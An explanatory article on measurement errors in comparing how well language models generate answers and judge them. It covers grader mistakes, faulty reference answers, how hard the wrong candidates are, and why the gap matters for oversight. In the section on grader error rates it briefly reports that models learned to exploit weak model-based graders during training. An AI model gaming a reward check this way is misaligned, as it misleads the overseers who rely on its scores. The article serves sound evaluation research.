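# Measurement errors in comparing how well language models generate and judge answers

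## What is compared when a model both answers and judges

When a question has a right answer, a large language model can produce an answer or judge a proposed one. Researchers compare the two abilities because a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones could, in principle, catch and discard its own mistakes. The difference between the abilities is usually called the generation-verification gap. Published measurements disagree about its size and sometimes about its direction. Part of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between models and tasks, and part comes from how researchers measure the two abilities.

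### One problem, three tests

Suppose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, includes 47 × 86. To test generation, a researcher gives the model only the problem and samples one answer. The model picks its words partly at random, so a second run may give a different answer. A grader, which may be a simple program or another model, then compares the sampled answer with the reference answer, the one the benchmark records as correct, which here is 4,042. If the model makes a carrying error and writes 3,942, the grader marks it wrong.

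"Judging" covers two tasks. In a *binary verdict*, the researcher shows the model a single candidate, such as 3,942, and the model has to call it correct or incorrect. In a *selection*, the researcher shows it several candidates together, such as 4,042, 3,942, 4,142 and 4,032, and it has to pick the best.

All three tests depend on the product of the same two numbers, but they differ in how easily a model that cannot multiply can pass by guessing. It has almost no chance of writing 4,042, an even chance of giving the right verdict, and a one-in-four chance of selecting the right answer. The difficulty of judging also depends on which wrong candidates are used. A model that can work out only the last digit, from 7 × 6 = 42, can reject 4,037 but not 3,942.

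### The scores and the gap

A handful of quantities recur in nearly every study:

- Generation accuracy, $G$: the share of problems on which one sampled answer from the model is correct.
- Acceptance rate, TPR (for "true positive rate"): the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts.
- Rejection rate, TNR (for "true negative rate"): the share of wrong candidates that the judge rejects.
- Balanced accuracy: $(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR})/2$. A judge that guesses scores 50%.
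- Base rate, $b$: the share of correct candidates in the set that the judge sees.
- Selection score, $S$: the share of problems on which the judge's pick is correct. When the candidates are the model's own sampled answers to one problem, they form a *pool*.

The gap is a judging score minus a generation score, so its size depends on which judging score is used. The share of verdicts that are right equals $b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-b)\cdot\mathrm{TNR}$, where $b$ is the share of candidates that are correct. This score can change with $b$ even when the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same. For example, a judge that accepts every candidate gets 90% of its verdicts right if 90% of the candidates are correct.

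Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore proposed a different quantity. They ran 37 models as solvers and as judges, with the judge facing its own answers (self-verification) or another model's (cross-verification). Their *verifier gain* starts from precision, the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct, and subtracts the solver's accuracy:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-b)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}-b .$$

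Here $b$ is the solver's accuracy, because the candidates are the solver's own output. The gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. Lu and colleagues checked this estimate by resampling with 144 solver–judge pairs, and it matched the measured gain more closely as they raised the limit from three attempts to ten.

The sign of the gap between a model's balanced accuracy as a judge and its generation accuracy does not by itself show whether judging adds information. Suppose one model answers 90% of problems correctly and, when judging its own answers, accepts 70% of the correct ones and rejects 70% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy is 20 points below its generation accuracy, but its precision is 0.63/0.66, or about 95%, so keeping only the answers it accepts would raise accuracy by about 5 points. Suppose a second model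 answers 10% of problems correctly and accepts every answer. Its balanced accuracy is 40 points above its generation accuracy, but its verdicts add no information because its precision is also 10%.

Other researchers make the comparison by having a model select from its own answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sample a pool of answers from a model, score one drawn at random, and then score the one that the model picks when it sees the whole pool. Their gap is $S_{\text{disc}}-S_{\text{gen}}$, the second score minus the first. An advantage of this design is that both scores apply the same metric to the same answers, so they have the same lowest and highest possible values. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use a similar method. They let a model rate its own answers, keep the better-rated ones, and subtract the accuracy of the original set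 from the accuracy of the answers they kept.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the same name for a different quantity. They take the share of problems on which at least one of $K$ sampled answers is correct (Pass@K) and subtract the share on which the judge picks a correct one. Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time, a pool contains a right answer 85% of the time, and the judge picks a right one 70% of the time. Jiang's gap is then 10 points and Saad-Falcon's is 15. If the judge improves to 80%, Jiang's gap grows to 20 and Saad-Falcon's shrinks to 5. A large gap reflects well on the judge under Jiang's definition but poorly under Saad-Falcon's, so a reported gap means little unless both scores are identified.

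Another reason to prefer comparisons within one problem is that a judge can do well across a mixed set just by recognizing which questions are hard. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early OpenAI attempt to measure generating and judging on the same scale. For example, suppose a judge accepts every answer to a short sum and rejects every answer to a long one. Because models get short sums right more often, its balanced accuracy will be well above 50%, even though it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one for any given sum. Saunders and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling two answers to the same question, letting the judge choose one, and measuring how much better the chosen answer was than an average one.

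### Three claims that seem to conflict

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that models learn generation more effectively than discrimination. Jiang and colleagues argue that models are not reliably better at selecting among their own answers than at producing an answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that models often verify facts more reliably than they produce them.

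These three claims answer somewhat different questions, and all three could be true of the same model at once. West and colleagues compare models with people. In their formal version, if a human and a model generate equally well, the human will discriminate better by some sizeable margin. A model could fit that pattern and still judge better than it generates in absolute terms. Jiang and colleagues compare a model with itself, using answers it wrote. Davidson and colleagues also compare a model with itself, but mainly using candidates that a user might propose, because they think people increasingly consult models as they would a search engine.

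### Why it matters whether judging adds information

Several training methods depend on the gap between a model's accuracy after filtering its answers and its accuracy before. In the form of self-improvement that Song and colleagues analyse, a model generates many answers, judges them, and then trains on the ones it rated well. They list three conditions for this to work: the answers must vary in quality, the verdicts must be informative, and the new model must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. Under those conditions, the improvement is at least as large as the gap, minus any accuracy lost because the new model reproduces the answers imperfectly. If the gap is zero, improvement is not guaranteed.

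In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Proofs often have no final number to check, so the verdict on the whole argument has to serve as the reward. Shao and colleagues write that the lack of a generation-verification gap in this domain "hinders further improvement". When they asked their generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the judging ability directly, starting from proofs that mathematicians had scored by hand. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced the human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. This agreement matters because, if the labels had been less informative than they appeared, their errors would have gone straight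 into the training data.

The other use is oversight, the supervision of model output that people find hard to evaluate unaided. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) describes "verification is easier than generation" as the principle behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) called the idea a "very general principle" and gave it as one of his reasons. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the difficulties of such oversight, explains that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could improve the stronger one.

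Nobody has shown that the principle holds everywhere. Saunders and colleagues, including Leike, listed its possible failure as a limitation of their work. Their example was advice on climate change, which may raise economic questions no easier to evaluate than the advice itself. The experiments on recursive self-critiquing also showed notable weaknesses when models had to evaluate chains of critiques without a human. If people hand part of the supervision to models, they need to know how reliable a model's verdicts are, and an inflated judging score would lead them to trust those verdicts too much.

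### Confounds

A confound here is anything that changes one of the two scores more than the other without any change in what the model can do. Song and colleagues point out that some benchmarks require a particular output format, so a model that trains on its own filtered answers may learn the format and get a higher generation score even though the underlying answers are the same. Davidson and colleagues note that a model rejects "The capital of France is Banana" far more easily than "The capital of France is London". Using "Banana" instead of "London" as the wrong answer therefore raises the judging score, although the model knows no more about France.

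Each decision in building a comparison gives a confound like this a way in.

| Step | What can go wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the generated answers | The grader rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, or accepts wrong ones | Generation score too low or too high |
| Choose the wrong candidates | They are easy to dismiss, unlike *hard* wrong candidates, which closely resemble a correct answer | Judging score too high |
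| Write the answer options | Length or wording gives the correct one away | Selection score too high |
| Set the base rate and the number of options | A guesser, or a judge with a yes-bias (a tendency to answer "correct" whatever the candidate), already scores well | Judging score looks better than it is |
| Word the question and read out the verdict | The prompt invites agreement, or the judge may reason at length and the generator may not | Either score, in either direction |
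| Choose whose answers to judge | A model may go easier on its own answers than on another model's | Judging score depends on the pairing |
| Build the pool for selection | Many pools hold only correct or only wrong answers, so there is nothing to choose | Gap shrinks towards zero |
| Let the model revise its answer | The test setup uses the correct answer to decide when to stop | Apparent self-correction too strong |
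| Pick the test problems | The model met them in training (contamination) | Both scores, perhaps unequally |

Keeping the problems and the model fixed removes some of these worries, though not all. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged words one at a time or listed all those that satisfied the rule. Chen and colleagues scored both tasks with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong inclusions and omissions. In one family of models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, scores rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing, so the gap stayed wide.

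The large gap between judging and listing is specific to listing a set in one pass without reasoning, so it does not show that the models are generally unable to generate words they can recognise. When Chen and colleagues asked the same models to write the rule as a short program, the program's output scored about 0.99, higher than the models' own judging. When they let GPT-5.1 reason before answering, its gap fell from 0.259 to 0.008. Even for one-pass listing without reasoning, Chen and colleagues treat the gap as an upper bound on how much writing out a set lowers the score, because the task also requires the model to label many words at once and decide when to stop.

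They also took another precaution worth copying, which was to use computer code and dictionary synonyms as well as word lists. Each source of truth has a different weakness. A dictionary omits some synonyms, program tests may miss a bug, and a mechanical rule may be too trivial to matter. Because the weaknesses differ, no single one can explain a result that appears with every source.

### Real gaps differ by task

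Two studies may disagree even if neither has a measurement error, because the true gap may vary with the kind of task. Davidson and colleagues divide gaps into three kinds.

A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, as when a person cannot recall a name but knows it on sight. A model usually judges an answer by choosing between two words, whereas to give a full answer it must get a whole sequence of words right. Researchers can measure this gap objectively and, in principle, trace it to particular training texts.

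A *computational* gap arises when finding a solution to a problem takes more work than checking one. In the arithmetic example, the gap depends on which question is asked. Finding two factors of 4,042 takes some searching, while confirming that 47 and 86 are factors takes a single multiplication. If the question instead asks for the product of 47 and 86, fully checking the answer means repeating the multiplication. A model might therefore show a large gap on the first question and none on the second, even if both measurements are sound. Arithmetic answers are as easy to grade as factual ones, but the skill draws on training examples too scattered to trace.

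A reader who admires Shakespeare but cannot write like him has an *aesthetic* gap between judging and generating. Davidson and colleagues note that models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. These cases have no agreed reference answer, so the grader's taste affects both the generation score and the judging score.

Results from Saunders and colleagues support the general point, though for a slightly different pair of abilities. They compared how well models detect that an answer is flawed with how well they write a critique that names the flaw. Models did better at detection on summaries and a logic puzzle, and better at critique on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that such gaps depend on the task.

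The studies behind the three conflicting claims differ in the kind of task, the models and several rows of the table at once. Davidson and colleagues tested isolated facts. Jiang and colleagues mixed school mathematics and trivia with truthfulness and instruction-following, and the language tests of West and colleagues leaned towards dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation and common sense. The disagreement is equally compatible with every measurement being sound and with artifacts explaining most of it. To tell which is true, someone would have to keep the model and the task the same and change one row at a time.

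## Grading the generated answers correctly

Researchers often use "verifier" for both graders and judges, but unlike a judge under test, a grader has access to the reference answer. Researchers usually use the same grade to compute the generation score and to decide whether the judge's verdict was right, so a grading error affects both measurements.

### From a response to a mark

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, describe grading as two functions applied in turn. The first, $\varepsilon$, picks the final answer out of a response $r$ to a question $q$. The second, $\psi$, returns 1 if that answer is equivalent to the reference answer $a_{\text{ref}}$ and 0 otherwise:

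$$E(q,r,a_{\text{ref}})=\psi\big(\varepsilon(q,r),\,a_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

A grader usually normalises both answers, or rewrites them in a standard form, before comparing them. For mathematics, it repairs small syntax errors, tidies the notation, simplifies the algebra and converts units.

Suppose a model works out 47 × 86 by adding 3,760 and 282, and ends its response with "so the product is 4042". Many test prompts ask for the final answer in a box, a formatting command that a program can easily find. This response has no box, so a program that looks only for boxes marks it wrong. A program that takes the last number in the response finds 4042, but must remove the comma from the reference answer, "4,042", before the two match.

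Extraction can lose many answers even when they are easy to compare. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark built from a nationwide exam, fixed rules recovered a final answer from only 74.1% of 95,072 responses to questions with whole-number answers. When the rules did find an answer, the resulting grade matched that of GPT-5, which had the reference answer, 99.31% of the time. Parsing a reference answer that isn't in a box can also change the expression, so the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends boxing it first.

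Equivalence is harder to check for answers more complicated than whole numbers. A grader that compares text will reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the reference answer was 448/15625, and the rule-based grader rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is the same number. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90°. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that a grader should reject an equivalent expression that isn't simplified if the question asked for a simplified one. For example, 2/4 is not a correct answer when the question is to simplify 2/4.

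Some responses have no final answer because they hit a length limit first. Liu and colleagues give these a third label, "Invalid", which also covers endless repetition, refusals, and questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer. About 7% of their test set gets this label. A truncated response is a failure to answer within the limit, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have solved the problem. Raising the limit may increase the generation score with no change in the model.

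The last kind of failure comes from the benchmark's reference answers, which can be wrong or incomplete. If someone recorded the product of 47 and 86 as 4,032, the grader will reject the correct answer, 4,042, and give credit to a model that makes the same mistake. Better extraction cannot fix this. An incomplete reference causes errors when a question has several correct answers. If the question asks for two factors of 4,042 and the reference is "47 and 86", a grader that compares answers will reject "43 and 94", which is also correct. A program that multiplies the two numbers would grade this question better than any comparison with the reference.

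### How one wrong mark enters both scores

The judge's acceptance and rejection rates are calculated against a grader's labels of which candidates are correct and which are wrong. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual practice and defines both rates by whether the candidate's final answer equals the reference answer.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 problems correctly, and the grader marks 10% of the correct answers wrong but never marks a wrong answer right. The grader then marks 63 answers right and 37 wrong, so measured generation accuracy is 63%. A perfect judge would accept the 70 correct answers, which include all 63 that the grader marked right, so its measured acceptance rate would be 100%. But it would reject only 30 of the 37 answers that the grader marked wrong, so its measured rejection rate would be 81%, and it would appear to miss 19%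 of the errors even though it missed none.

What happens to the gap depends on the judging score and on where the candidates come from:

| Judging score of the perfect judge | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are right, on the model's own answers | 100 − 70 = 30 | 93 − 63 = 30 |
| Balanced accuracy, on the model's own answers | 100 − 70 = 30 | 90.5 − 63 = 27.5 |
| Precision (share of accepted answers that are correct), on the model's own answers | 100 − 70 = 30 | 90 − 63 = 27 |
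| Any of these, on candidates whose labels do not come from the grader | 100 − 70 = 30 | 100 − 63 = 37 |

In the first row, grading errors lower both scores by 7 points, so the gap between them stays the same. In the last row, the researcher shows the judge the reference answer and a wrong answer written for the purpose, so grading errors affect only the generation score and the gap changes by the full 7 points.

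Even in the first row, the errors cancel only if the judge accepts the correct answers that the grader missed. Call the true generation accuracy $G$, the share of correct answers that the grader misses $m$, and the share of those missed answers that the judge accepts $t$. Measured generation falls by $Gm$. The share of right verdicts loses $Gmt$, where the judge was right and the mark was not, but gains $Gm(1-t)$, where the judge made the same mistake as the grader and gets credit for it. The measured gap is therefore too large by

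$$Gm-\big(Gmt-Gm(1-t)\big)=2Gm(1-t).$$

With $t=0.8$ in the example, this comes to 2.8 points. If the judge's only mistakes are rejecting the seven answers that the grader missed, its measured score is 100% when its true score is 93%. The measured gap is then 37 points, while the true gap is 23.

Shared mistakes like these are likely when the grader and the judge are the same model, or when both misread the same unusual formats. Using different models only partly solves the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy graders, cites a finding that the errors of nine frontier models acting as judges are so correlated that their votes together provide about as much information as two independent votes.

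A grader that accepts wrong answers narrows the measured gap between generation and judging. Suppose 70 of 100 generated answers are correct, and the grader accepts all 70 but also 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The generation score rises from 70% to 73%, while a perfect judge's score falls from 100% to 97% because it rejects those three answers. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 24.

Selection from a model's own pool, the design that Jiang and colleagues used, is less sensitive to grading errors because the same grader scores both the randomly drawn answer and the selected one. If the grader rejects a share $m$ of correct answers and accepts a share $f$ of wrong ones, and these rates are the same for drawn and selected answers, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $(1-m-f)$. For example, true scores of 70% and 80% become 63% and 72% when $m$ is 10% and $f$ is zero, so a gap of 10 points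 becomes 9. The gap keeps its sign as long as $m+f$ is below 1. The rates differ if the judge tends to select answers in conventional formats, because the grader then rejects a smaller share of correct answers among the selected ones than among the drawn ones. This makes the judge appear to have found more correct answers than it did.

### Why strong generators suffer most

The same number of wrong reference answers causes more measurement error when the generator makes few real errors. Suppose 2 of 100 reference answers are wrong, and a strong generator is marked wrong on 5 problems. If it solved the 2 faulty problems correctly, 2 of its 5 marked errors are correct answers. A perfect judge accepts both, so its measured rejection rate is 60% instead of 100%. This is the worst case, since the generator may also have failed one or both of those problems. For a weak generator marked wrong on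 50 problems, at most 2 of the 50 answers are correct, so the same judge's measured rate is at least 96%.

Missed correct answers have the same effect even when the reference answers are perfect. If the grader misses 14% of correct answers, a perfect judge will appear to reject 88% of the errors of a generator that is right half the time, and 44% of the errors of one that is right 90% of the time. So when researchers such as Zhou and colleagues find that judges reject a smaller share of stronger generators' errors, some of the drop could come from correct answers mislabeled as wrong. Zhou and colleagues guarded against missed answers by adding an LLM grader to Math-Verify, an open-source program that parses and compares mathematical expressions. But a second grader that relies on the same reference answer will not reveal that the reference is wrong.

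Faulty benchmark items seem common enough to matter for current models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers on six physics benchmarks and found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. Benchmark flaws accounted for 63% of the audited error cases, although grader errors were more common on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved over 90% of each benchmark's problems at least once in four attempts. The corrected scores for four of the benchmarks exclude the faulty items, so they differ from the old scores partly because the set of problems changed.

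Some of a strong model's remaining errors are real mistakes, not noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. Frontier models of the time still failed some elementary word problems on the cleaned versions. Vendrow and colleagues argue that label errors had been hiding these failures. These real errors are the useful ones for testing a judge, but a benchmark that the generator answers almost perfectly may contain only a handful of them.

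### How often graders err

Rule-based graders rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used ones, including Math-Verify, on mathematical answers labelled by GPT-4o, whose labels agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct, but they recognised only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder set of problems. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify recognised just 47%. The graders also rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model had written them. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only stronger models can solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. A rule-based grader may therefore understate the difference between a strong generator and a weak one.

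For judging scores, the more useful number is the share of "wrong" answers that are in fact correct. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader called Prime Verifier had marked wrong, and had two language models check them against the reference answers. Both models labeled 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, correct. Xu and colleagues checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake. Measured against the grader's labels, a perfect judge would appear to reject only about 61% of wrong answers. The grader's errors most often came from ordinary words in one of the two answers, then from formatting, then from differences in notation, such as when one answer used an interval and the other an inequality.

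Rules reject a larger share of correct answers when the answers are less uniform, though these estimates are also less certain. In *StudyBench* (2026), rules accepted 11.0% of 6,720 answers by a small model, Qwen3-8B. A language model then accepted 1,753 of the rejected answers, which would raise the generation score to 37.1%. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compares a grader based on Math-Verify with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rules accepted 22.2% of the answers that Gemini accepted, and did worst on lists and free text. Both comparisons treat every answer the language model accepted as correct, so they overstate the rules' failures to the extent that it accepted wrong answers.

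Language models are often too generous as graders. In the study of noisy rewards that supplied the 448/15625 example, a rule-based grader missed 52 correct answers out of 500 items and accepted no wrong ones. A language model missed 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response with only empty boxes where the answer should have been −50. The rule-based grader understated the generation score by about 10 points, and the language model overstated it by about 17. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes errors in opposite directions. On 400 responses, its strict symbolic grader accepted no wrong answers, while an 8-billion-parameter language model gave credit for unfinished work.

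Graders do not always err in the same direction. *Checking the Checkers* mentions one model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The review also reports that Llama-3-70B accepted, on average, 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Ordinary test answers rarely look like that, but Huang and colleagues saw models learn to exploit such weaknesses when a model-based grader supplied their training reward. A generator trained this way needs to be tested with a different grader.

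Graders can differ widely in accuracy on the same answers. On mathematical answers with human-checked labels, Chen and colleagues found that Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time, GPT-4o 95.8%, and their own 7-billion-parameter xVerify model 96.4%. The grader in LM Eval Harness, a widely used testing framework, was right only 28.3% of the time. Liu and colleagues report much lower accuracy on mathematics, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 84.1% for their best model. But they made their test deliberately difficult by removing the answers on which weaker models agreed, so their figures don't measure error rates on ordinary output.

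### Letting a model match answers to the reference

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct case for using a language model as the grader. In *answer matching*, the generator sees only the question, and a second model decides whether its answer means the same as the reference answer. The paper compares this with asking the second model to judge the answer without the reference.

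They measure agreement with the true marks by Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2+\left(1-\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 .$$

$P_o$ is the share of answers on which the two sets of marks agree, $p$ and $q$ are the shares of answers that each set marks correct, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A $\pi$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If 70% of answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its $\pi$ is −0.18. The grader in the earlier example, which marked 63% of answers correct when 70% were, agrees with the truth 93% of the time and has a $\pi$ of 0.84.

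Chandak and colleagues first graded answers by Qwen2.5-7B to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached a $\pi$ of 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but 0.72 when it judged the same answers without the reference. Since about half the answers were correct, these values correspond to raw agreement of roughly 98%, 99% and 86%. Matching is easier because the grader does not need to know how to solve the problem. However, the test treated Math-Verify's marks as correct, so a matcher would have been marked wrong for correctly accepting an answer that Math-Verify's rules had missed.

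Another of their results shows why checking only a grader's total is not enough. They gave the model each multiple-choice option separately and counted a problem as solved if the model accepted the correct option and rejected all the others. This put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But $\pi$ was only 0.43, so the two methods often disagreed about which problems the model had solved. Errors like this would hardly change the generation score, but they would make many of the labels for a judge wrong.

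MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, have answers in ordinary language that rules cannot reliably compare, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from four models on each benchmark by hand. They kept only the questions that had a single correct answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. Given the reference answer, DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the smaller, 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Models that judged without the reference answer did worse on both benchmarks. For the strongest of them, more than 80% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

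These results give good reason to use a recent model as a matcher on questions with one correct answer, but they do not extend to proofs, translations or problems with many solutions. The human graders also worked from the reference answers, since few people could have solved such a range of questions unaided. The matcher's close agreement with them therefore does not show that the references were right. Chandak and colleagues did not test answers designed to fool the matcher, so the agreement figures apply only to genuine attempts to answer.

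### Checking the marks

Because rules and models tend to err in opposite directions, a researcher can use each to find the other's mistakes. A reasonable procedure, before computing any gap, is:

1. Mark every answer with both a rule-based grader and a language model that has the question and the reference answer. The language model should not be the judge under test. Count truncated and unreadable responses separately.
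2. Settle the disagreements by hand. This may be quick: in KCSAT-ML the two graders disagreed on 483 of 70,431 responses. If there are too many, as there would be in StudyBench, grade a random sample and estimate the error rate of each grader from it.
3. Audit the items that the judge "got wrong", especially answers that it accepted and both graders rejected. The auditor should solve the problem before looking at the reference answer, because this is the step that can catch a wrong reference.
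4. Audit a random sample of the items on which the judge and the marks agree, without showing the auditor the verdict.
5. Correct the labels and recompute both scores on the same set of problems.

Step 4 is easy to skip, but skipping it biases the audit in the judge's favour. Rechecking only the judge's apparent mistakes can turn some of them into successes, but it cannot reveal apparent successes that were really mistakes, such as when the judge and the graders both rejected a correct answer.

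The size of the audit should depend on how many errors the generator makes. By the "rule of three", which *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* uses for its own grader, finding no errors in $n$ randomly sampled marks puts the grader's error rate below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 100 marks still allows for an error rate of about 3%. That is tolerable if the generator fails half the problems. But if only 5% of its answers are marked wrong, grading errors could account for most of its apparent failures, and it is better to check every answer marked wrong.

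## How the difficulty of wrong answers sets the judging score

Even with perfect labels, the choice of wrong answers can determine whether the gap is positive or negative. Consider the earlier example of "Banana" and "London" as false capitals of France. Suppose a model judging statements about capital cities accepts 90% of the correct ones, rejects all the false ones like "Banana", and rejects 60% of those like "London". Its balanced accuracy is 95% if all the wrong answers are like "Banana" and 75% if they are all like "London". If the same model can name the right capital 80% of the time, the gap is +15 points on the first test and −5 on the second.

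The rejection rate is an average over wrong answers. Write $r(x,\tilde y)$ for the probability that the judge rejects the wrong answer $\tilde y$ to question $x$, and $D$ for the procedure that supplies the questions and wrong answers. Then

$$\mathrm{TNR}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde y)\sim D}\big[r(x,\tilde y)\big].$$

The same judge can have a very different TNR when $D$ changes. Balanced accuracy changes by half as much as the TNR, and so does any gap computed from it. Davidson and colleagues make this dependence explicit by defining a verification score that averages over a distribution of plausible incorrect answers to each question.

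An average rejection rate can also hide how unevenly a judge's failures are spread across wrong answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical paper on systems that return an answer only after it passes several checks, lets the chance of a false acceptance differ from one wrong answer to the next. Suppose two judges each reject 80% of wrong answers on average. The first has a 20% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, while the second always accepts the same 20% of wrong answers and always rejects the rest. If an answer has to pass three independent checks by the same judge, the first judge lets through 0.8% of wrong answers and the second still lets through 20%.

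### Ways to make a wrong answer

Researchers have several methods for producing wrong candidates, and each one asks something different of the judge.

| Method | Example | What the judge needs in order to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Take the answer to an unrelated question | "Banana" as the capital of France | A sense of what kind of answer fits |
| Swap in something of the same kind | "London" as the capital of France | The fact itself |
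| Shift a number | A share index 1% above its true closing value | The fact, to the right precision |
| Use an answer that was true at another time | Last week's number-one song | The fact and its date |
| Have a model write from altered facts | A fluent summary that names the wrong person | A comparison of each detail with the source |
| Insert an error into a correct solution | A sound multiplication with one digit changed | The place where the argument breaks |
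| Collect the mistakes that a model makes unprompted | 3,942 for 47 × 86, after a carrying error | Anything from a glance to a full solution |

These methods can differ within a single study. Davidson and colleagues compare how well frontier models recall and verify closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers. To make the false versions, they shift the index by up to 2%, change game scores by 1 to 10 points, and alter two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20. They attribute the differences between the three topics to how much has been written about each. They may well be right, but the wrong answers also differ from topic to topic, and nobody knows whether an index value 1% off is as hard to reject as a game score 5 points off. Their comparison of older and newer events within one topic avoids this problem because they make the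 false versions the same way for every year.

Errors that a language model inserts into a correct solution may also not resemble the mistakes that models make on their own (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Hard2Verify*). For instance, an inserted error may clash with the correct steps around it, whereas a model that makes a mistake early on often carries it through consistently. A judge that is good at spotting such clashes could score well on inserted errors and poorly on natural ones.

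### GPT-4 and the altered summaries

The best-known demonstration of this effect is *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), in which West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 examples from each of thirteen language datasets. To score generation, they showed each model response to three crowd workers and accepted it if a majority found it acceptable. To score judging, they had the model choose from several candidate answers and gave credit only for the human-written reference answer. On ten of the thirteen datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generation but did worse than people at judging. Both models did so on seven.

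Most of these datasets already had wrong options. For two of them, FaithDial (conversations based on a document) and XSUM (short summaries of news articles), West and colleagues made their own:

- An easy wrong answer was a human-written response to a different document.
- A moderately hard one was the correct response with up to two names or other entities replaced by random ones from the training data.
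- For a hard one, they replaced up to two entities in the source document with others of the same type from that document. GPT-4 then wrote a response based on the altered version.

On XSUM, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100% of the time when the alternatives were easy to rule out and 19% when they were hard to rule out. The drop on FaithDial was much smaller. People remained accurate at every level of difficulty.

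The 19% figure is low enough to need an explanation beyond difficulty. If GPT-4 could not tell the summaries apart at all, it would score 50% by guessing between two summaries, 25% with four and 20% with five. With 500 examples, 19% is indistinguishable from guessing among five options but clearly worse than guessing among four or fewer. If there were only two, GPT-4 chose the altered summary about four times out of five, which would mean that something about the altered summaries made GPT-4 more likely to choose them.

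One possible explanation for the lower scores on the hard test is who wrote the wrong summaries. GPT-4 wrote the hard ones, while people wrote the easy ones and the correct summary. The two tests therefore differed both in how closely the wrong answer matched the article and in who wrote it. GPT-4 may have been biased toward its own style of writing. The experiment did not test for this, but another of West and colleagues' results makes it more plausible. When crowd workers compared GPT-4's responses with human ones, they often preferred GPT-4's, commonly because they were longer, more elegant or more informative. GPT-3.5 also did worse on the hard summaries, though it hadn't written them, so a bias toward one's own text (discussed in a later section) cannot fully explain the results. A bias toward polished prose could affect both models.

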